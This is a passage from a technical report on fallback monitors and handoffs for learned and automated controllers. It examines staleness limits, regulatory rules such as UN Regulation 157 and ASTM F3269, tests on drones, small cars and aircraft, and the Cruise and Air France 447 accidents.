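A second setting limits how much position error the filter may build up before it resets. A larger value lets the drone ignore larger GPS errors, but also lets errors from the compass and inertial sensors grow further before GPS corrects them. If operators set the limit to zero, the filter limits the effect of a suspicious reading instead of rejecting it. This can keep a drone with a poor GPS signal navigating, but makes it more sensitive to false readings.

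PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)* recommends dead-reckoning mode for missions that cross areas without satellite navigation, when the operator would rather keep flying than trigger a failsafe. The drone must have another source of position or velocity, such as an optical flow sensor, which measures how the ground appears to move beneath it. It must also have a reliable satellite signal before take-off.

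The estimate lasts much longer with the extra sensor. If the sensor keeps the velocity error below 0.1 m/s, the position error grows by at most 6 metres in a minute, compared with 36 metres in the earlier accelerometer example. The mode also makes the return to satellite navigation smoother by avoiding sudden jumps in the estimate.

Drones that lose track of their position outside this mode may switch to a simpler one. In the forum post *PX4 1.16 RC1*, a user testing that pre-release version describes a drone dropping from position mode, which needs GPS, to altitude mode, in which the autopilot holds the height and the pilot controls sideways movement. The user wanted to lengthen the delay before the switch, but the setting had disappeared, apparently because the developers had hard-coded the delays. A hard-coded delay is easier to test, but operators can't adjust it to suit a noisy receiver.

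PX4's default single-filter setup, according to its documentation, protects a drone against some faults, such as lost data, but not against a sensor whose readings are too inaccurate for the filter to compensate.

### The fault-tolerant time interval in cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, uses a fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time from a fault to when a hazardous event could follow if no safety mechanism acts. The vehicle must detect the fault and respond to it within this interval. The standard gives no general figure, because the interval depends on the vehicle and the hazard.

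Engineers have to end the interval when the car leaves the recoverable set. In the earlier example of a radar that freezes after measuring 60 metres, the car could hit the obstacle 2.6 seconds after the last real reading, but the brakes must take effect within 0.94 seconds to prevent the collision. An interval that ended at the collision would be almost three times as long as the car has to start braking.

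ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A neural network can misread a scene even when its hardware and software work as designed, and ISO 21448 covers hazards of that kind.

### Handing over to a human driver

A car can also hand control to its driver, who serves as the backup controller. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for this in automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without further input from the driver. These systems may operate at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. It applies whether or not the system uses machine learning.

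The car starts the handoff with a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. It must make this request as soon as it detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation, or an unplanned event such as roadworks. The times then run as follows:

- **0 seconds:** The car makes the request and turns off any on-board entertainment that the driver was allowed to use.
- **By 4 seconds:** It must make the warning more urgent.
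- **10 seconds at the earliest:** If the driver has not taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill.

During the manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in the first 10 seconds and another 163 metres while it stops. For a planned event, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit, the regulation requires the car to make the request early enough to stop before that point. The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit at a steady 130 km/h, or 201 metres before it at 60 km/h.

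The 10-second wait is far longer than any staleness limit calculated for the car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s. It gives the driver time to look up and understand the traffic, and it is safe only if the automated system can still drive. The regulation treats the failure of one sensor as an ordinary failure unless something else also affects safety. The car therefore needs enough other sensors to keep driving for 10 seconds and then stop, which takes 19 seconds in total at 130 km/h.

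If a collision is imminent and braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent it, the system also has to perform an emergency manoeuvre itself, with full braking if necessary, rather than rely on the driver to respond.

The car must ask the driver to take over (a transition demand) if the driver has been out of the seat for more than one second or has unfastened the seat belt. While the driver is seated, the car monitors signs of attention, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If fewer than two of these signs have shown in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the car gives a warning and must make a transition demand at most 15 seconds later.

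If a driver loses consciousness just after showing both signs, a car that uses all the time allowed could continue for 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the request and 10 more before the manoeuvre starts. At 130 km/h, it would travel 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. For most of that time the car has no human backup, though this is not dangerous in itself because the automated system is still driving normally.

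Some cars can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre to reach a safer place to stop. If the sensors detect nothing behind the car in a normal traffic lane, the regulation requires the car to assume that another vehicle is just beyond sensor range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. For a hard shoulder, the assumed speed is much lower.

This is a worst-case calculation like the ones for unseen objects. Suppose the speed limit is 130 km/h and the automated car has slowed to 80 km/h before moving into a slower lane. If the driver behind starts to brake 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre, the regulation's limits on braking and distance require the sensors to cover about 87 metres to the rear. If the automated car has slowed to 60 km/h, they must cover about 124 metres, so slowing down first makes the lane change harder.

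After the manoeuvre, the system turns itself off and the car can't drive away without manual input. The driver can turn automated driving on again only after restarting the engine. This rule is much stricter than the automatic return conditions in the research designs, and it keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth between the driver and the system after a stop.

### The newer UN regulation on automated driving

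Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on certain roads. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved broader rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One part is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The other is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement.

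Regulation 185 was still a draft in early October 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

The new rules rely less on fixed tests than older ones do. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) and monitoring of vehicles in use. This could suit a staleness limit that changes with speed and distance, because a manufacturer could justify the calculation instead of meeting one fixed limit. Regulators would then have to check that calculation, which is harder than enforcing a fixed limit.

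The fallback requirements changed late in the drafting. For example, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a May 2026 proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in part of one annex. Regulation 157 has also changed since its 2023 text, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a further supplement as adopted.

### Aviation rules for untrusted functions

The rules most closely related to learned controllers come from aviation. ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard from November 2021, describes how to use a fallback monitor to limit the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) compare this standard with preliminary recommendations they compiled at NASA to inform US aviation regulators. The recommendations explicitly cover functions that use machine learning, but they are not binding.

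The ASTM standard requires a component called the input manager to supply the monitor with assured data. Brat and Pai recommend that the monitor check that its inputs are valid and trusted, and that it be able to clean up data from different sources. They also want inputs to reach the right component, because an accurate reading can be as harmful as an inaccurate one if it measures the wrong quantity.

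A trusted input can still be old, such as a correct reading that a certified sensor produced two seconds ago. Neither requirement, as Brat and Pai give it, sets a maximum age. An engineer who follows these requirements has to include age in the validity test and calculate the limit for the particular aircraft.

Brat and Pai recommend that the monitor detect an approaching violation and call the backup controller "in time to preserve safe operation". This wording suits aircraft of very different speeds, but designers must work out how much time that is. The ASTM standard requires designers to deal with latency, stability and sudden changes when control switches. It also requires exactly one source of output at any time, so that the learned controller and the backup can't both command the aircraft.

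The recommendations also address common-cause failures. Conditions that make the learned controller fail must not disable the monitor or the backup controller, so all three must not depend on one camera. Brat and Pai also recommend verifying the backup controller from any state in which the monitor might call it.

The two documents differ on how much work the learned controller itself needs. The ASTM standard allows functions that haven't gone through the usual development checks, although it warns designers against using a monitor to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai would keep all the usual obligations, because the controller and the monitor may interact in unexpected ways. Their position is safer but hard to apply to neural networks, because the usual checks don't work well on them, which is largely why fallback monitors are attractive.

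Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical monitor may raise more false alarms. They don't specify an acceptable rate, and the robot-arm experiments showed that the right rate depends on the drawbacks of a handoff.

### Fixed timeouts and limits based on error

A fixed timeout needs only a clock and a reliable time stamp. It works when a sensor stops sending data, and it doesn't depend on the estimator's own error estimate. These are good reasons to use one even though it doesn't account for speed or distance.

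A limit on estimation error lets the timing of a handoff adapt to the situation. Wong, Schierman and colleagues tested such a limit on a simulated jet engine in *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*. The normal controller used a Kalman filter to estimate thrust, which engines have no sensor to measure. A monitor compared the filter's values for six other quantities, including shaft speeds, temperatures and pressures, with those from the simulated engine. If any differed by more than 1%, a simpler controller took over. The researchers chose 1% because it gave enough protection in their examples without being too cautious, so another engine might need a different limit.

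The monitored values often exceeded their limits for a moment and then returned. Keeping the backup controller in charge for the rest of the flight after such a brief error would be safe, but Wong and colleagues thought it might be too cautious.

A 1% limit on the difference between predicted and measured values works only while new readings arrive. If a sensor stops sending data, the monitor has nothing to compare with the prediction, so the difference can't exceed the limit. A limit on the filter's calculated uncertainty would still work, but only if the filter's model is right. A designer therefore needs both a timeout for missing data and an error limit for data that disagree with the prediction. The handoff should start as soon as either limit is exceeded.

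### When the backup is short of data too

A good backup avoids the data that may have failed. In Wong and colleagues' engine, the simpler controller used a directly measured pressure ratio instead of the estimated thrust, so a bad thrust estimate could not affect it. The other systems vary in how far they achieve this:

| System | What starts the handoff | Response | What the response still needs |
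|---|---|---|---|
| ETCS in Germany | 40 seconds since the last message was created | Service brake | Working brakes, but no radio |
| F-16 Auto GCAS | A predicted collision with the ground | Roll level and pull up | Working navigation |
| ArduPilot rover | Estimated error above a threshold | Stop | Very little on level ground |
| PX4 position mode | Loss of a usable position | Altitude mode | A height measurement and a pilot |
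| UN Regulation 157 | A failure, a road event or an unavailable driver | Handoff to the driver, or a stop | An attentive driver, or a view of the lane and traffic |

The problem is easiest for the train and the rover because they can stop without the missing information. Auto GCAS leaves it to the pilot.

Regulation 157 comes closest to a rule for a backup that has lost some of its own data. After a severe failure, the car may start its minimum risk manoeuvre immediately and may brake harder than 4 m/s². If it can't detect the lane markings, it must follow a suitable path based on the surrounding traffic and the road. The regulation allows for the system failing to meet all its requirements in this situation, but the system should still aim for a safe handoff to the driver.

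But the car may have lost the sensors it needs to find such a path. Suppose it is travelling at 130 km/h in the middle of a typical lane and has to stop using only its last heading estimate, which is wrong by half a degree. Braking at 4 m/s², it drifts 1.4 metres sideways and leaves the lane. Braking at 8 m/s² halves the drift to 0.7 metres, so the car would probably stay in the lane. Harder braking gives the driver behind less time to react, so the manufacturer has to decide in advance which risk is greater.

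## How have these handoffs performed in tests and in accidents?

In tests with good data, fallback monitors have prevented many of the collisions that learned controllers would otherwise have caused. The tests below provide much less evidence about stale data, because none measured how a handoff gets worse as the state estimate ages. In the two accidents at the end of this section, the automated system responded promptly, and the serious harm came from what happened after that response.

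### Drones with poor satellite navigation

Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated delivery drones whose position data were wrong. A learned controller, trained only on accurate positions, kept the drones apart by telling each one, every second, to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Each simulation had about 65 drones cruising at 20 m/s on crossing and merging routes, and any two that came within 100 metres counted as a near collision. The errors reached 60 metres in position and 2 m/s in speed, and always made the traffic look safer than it was.

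The researchers compared two filters. Both begin by working out the most dangerous traffic situation that fits the reported positions:

- The **action filter** checks where each of the three commands would lead one second later, and replaces the learned controller's choice if it fails a safety condition.
- The **observation filter** gives the worst-case positions to the learned controller and lets it choose the command.

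The observation filter worked far better. Its results over 100 simulations per setting, in near collisions per simulation, were:

| Navigation error, as a share of the maximum | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The action filter made no measurable difference. When the navigation was good, its most cautious setting overrode almost every command, but the drones were no safer. Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the filter looks one second ahead while the learned controller resolves conflicts over many seconds, so the filter's corrections interrupt manoeuvres that would have worked.

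With accurate navigation, there were 8 near collisions with the observation filter and 2 without it. The filter seems to have made things worse, but if the near collisions were independent events, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine.

The filter also needs a realistic error limit. When it was set for a tenth of the maximum error, near collisions were almost as common as with no filter once the true error reached a quarter of the maximum. The best setting allowed for a position error of 42 metres, the distance a drone travels in 2.1 seconds at cruising speed. The same method could therefore handle a position estimate about two seconds old, but the study did not test errors that grow with time.

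Neither filter hands control to a backup controller, so the study is about how to use a doubtful estimate while the learned controller keeps flying. This approach works only if the learned controller responds sensibly to the worst case. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that a regulator may still value the action filter's formal guarantee more than the observation filter's better results.

### Racing cars a tenth of full size

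*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* tested a complete Simplex design. Its learned controller was a neural network that steered a small racing car from camera images. The monitor used the reachability check described earlier to test whether the car could reach a wall, an obstacle or another car's predicted path within one second. The backup controller steered towards the widest gap at no more than 0.3 m/s, and stopped if anything came within half a metre.

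The researchers also put two conventional controllers in the network's place. One followed the centre line of the track, and the other was a faster version of the backup. They simulated 12 combinations of speed, traffic and obstacles, with five one-minute runs of each. Added up, the published collision rates come to:

| Normal controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, with the monitor |
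|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Centre-line follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The monitor prevented most of the network's collisions, but the remaining 12 are far too many for a safety mechanism. One likely reason is that the monitor checked only for a collision within the next second. It didn't check that the backup could still keep the car safe after that second, which the Simplex safety proof requires. Looking further ahead eliminated the collisions in later runs, but the backup then drove much more of the time.

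The gap follower's result suggests that the backup itself may cause crashes. All ten of the gap follower's collisions with the monitor running happened at 0.5 m/s in the lighter traffic, where it had never crashed without the monitor. The paper doesn't explain this. Nobody had verified the backup, and it had many chances to do harm because the monitor classified more than 80% of the normal controller's commands in those runs as unsafe.

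Further simulations tested the effect of uncertainty about the car's position. With an exact position and an exact model of the car, the network kept control 80% of the time. When the position had to be estimated and the model's parameters were uncertain by 45%, this fell to 1.6%. The monitor had accurate information about the uncertainty and took control more often than necessary. If it treated an out-of-date estimate as current, it would take control too rarely.

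The results from the physical cars cover only computing time. With 25 milliseconds allowed per check, the car's computer missed at most 0.03% of its deadlines on average. At 20 checks per second, that is at most about one late check every three minutes.

### A pendulum and a rover on real hardware

Nesti and colleagues ran both their Simplex designs on physical machines. In the first, a small neural network balanced a pendulum on a rotating arm, with a conventional controller as backup. The monitor calculated an instability index every 2 milliseconds. The index was 0 when the pendulum was balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup could recover. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and gave control back only when it fell to 0.1, which prevented rapid switching between the two controllers.

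When somebody pushed the pendulum, it drifted towards instability under the network's control, and the backup controller stabilised it. The researchers show one run of this and give no success rate. They also left out the next-state prediction needed for a full guarantee, because computing time was limited and the pendulum never left the recoverable set in their tests.

This monitor checks for one kind of stale data. If the network's latest command is late, the backup takes over. The check is useful because, in 10,000 samples, the slowest pass through the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. But it measures only the age of the command, and the pendulum's sensors worked throughout, so the test did not show how the handoff performs when sensor data is stale.

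The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor. Its network had trained by reinforcement learning in simulation and steered using three distances from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The monitor reduced the permitted speed in two steps as obstacles got closer, and then stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers tried two disturbances:

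- They threw a cardboard box in front of the rover. The monitor ordered a stop within one lidar period, or 100 milliseconds.
- They doubled the network's speed commands, to imitate a cyber-attack. The rover weaved and the monitor slowed it several times, but it reached the end without hitting anything.

Both are good tests of a misbehaving controller, but neither tests a failure of the lidar, which the network and the monitor share. If the lidar had kept returning an old scan of a clear corridor, neither the network nor the monitor would have detected the box.

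### Taxiing aircraft

The Collins Aerospace system described earlier, which uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway, had several monitors with different data sources. According to the project's website, Assured Autonomy, the demonstration used Boeing's taxiing platform and a simulated defect in the learned component. Besides the run at four in the afternoon, Cofer shows the reverse case, in which a network trained on afternoon images drove at noon. The monitor slowed or stopped the aircraft when it predicted too large a deviation from the centreline.

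The design also has a fourth monitor that checks whether the camera images resemble the training images. This check helps determine when the aircraft can resume normal driving after a temporary intervention. Cofer's slides don't give the number of runs or indicate whether the aircraft was real.

Another test in the same research programme did interfere with the camera. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes trials in a simulator and on a small test aircraft. On the aircraft, when noise or an obstruction spoiled the camera feed, the system detected the problem and stopped the aircraft until it could safely resume. The system also steered around an obstacle. The Berkeley team that took part had developed the Eyes-Closed Safety Kernel described earlier.

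This is the only hardware test in this section in which the learned controller lost a sensor it needed. It shows that this kind of handoff can work at taxiing speed, where stopping is usually safe. But DARPA doesn't report the number of runs, the detection time or the stopping distance, so an engineer can't use the test to set a staleness limit.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified for testing flight software. *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* (Trimble) reported that learned controllers from four companies flew it in December 2022. They fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons while a safety pilot was on board. DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the simulations but no major problems.

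A safety pilot and a system of "safety trips" protect the aircraft. The pilot has a switch to disconnect the learned controller. The safety trips, according to The Air Current, date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. Pilots never had to use the switch during dogfights in a later series of flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

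This is encouraging for the learned controllers, but it doesn't test the handoff, because nobody needed one. The statement covers the pilots' switch and gives no count of automatic safety trips. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials also declined to give the learned controllers' win/loss ratio. A short record with no takeovers can occur even when the failure rate is fairly high. Even 30 flights without a takeover would be consistent with needing one on one flight in ten on average.

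The flights also avoided the problem of bad data. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a test pilot, notes that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors or contested environments.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports September 2024 flights of the same aircraft with an automatic safety filter, which blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The filter completed all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. This is the best flight evidence here that such a filter can restrain a controller that is doing the wrong thing, but the controller was a human, whose mistakes may not resemble a neural network's. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a neural network running under a safety filter in a simulation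 of the X-62A.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the boards of Cruise and General Motors, and its report (2024) includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras until the final stop, but the software did not keep track of her.

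The car misclassified the impact even though its sensors were still supplying new data. No staleness limit would have expired, and an earlier handoff would not have helped. The error was in the choice of fallback. The car pulled over, which was safe for the pedestrian only if the classification was right. Staying still would have been safe after any kind of impact.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. That is a sensible default on a city street, though not in fast traffic. A better rule would require stronger evidence for moving than for staying put. For example, before moving, the car could check that the space under and around it is clear, using a sensor that did not contribute to the first classification.

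The Cruise case is limited evidence about Simplex because the same automated system drove the car, interpreted the crash and chose the response. The car did not switch from a learned controller to a separate, verified backup.

### Air France 447

Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Its autopilot was conventional software with no learned parts. This account follows the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigator.

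The aircraft, an Airbus A330, measured its airspeed with three probes. Ice crystals blocked them at cruising altitude, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly by hand. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, in which the wings lose much of their lift. The events then ran as follows:

- **0 seconds:** The autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying soon began to pull the nose up, and the aircraft climbed.
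- **46 seconds:** A continuous stall warning began.
- **About 1 minute:** The last of the airspeed displays became correct again, but the aircraft was already stalling.
- **4 minutes 23 seconds:** The aircraft hit the sea.

The monitoring software correctly detected that the speed readings disagreed and stopped the autopilot from acting on false speeds. Having three probes did not prevent the failure because the same cause affected all of them. The crew then had to fly with the same unreliable speeds that had made the autopilot disconnect.

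The crew had a fallback that didn't need airspeed, which was to set a known nose angle and engine thrust, both of which the aircraft measures by other means. Holding roughly the attitude and thrust it already had would probably have kept the aircraft safe for the minute that the airspeed readings were wrong. The crew did not carry out the procedure, and the BEA found that the co-pilots had not trained for it at high altitude. Someone who is surprised may not be able to use a documented fallback within a few seconds.

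A data validity check later made things worse. The software treated readings of the wings' angle to the airflow as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots (111 km/h). In the deep stall the measured speed fell below that, so the stall warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose and the warning came back.

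The accident can't show how often such a handoff fails. The BEA studied earlier flights on which aircraft of the same family lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and those crews kept control.
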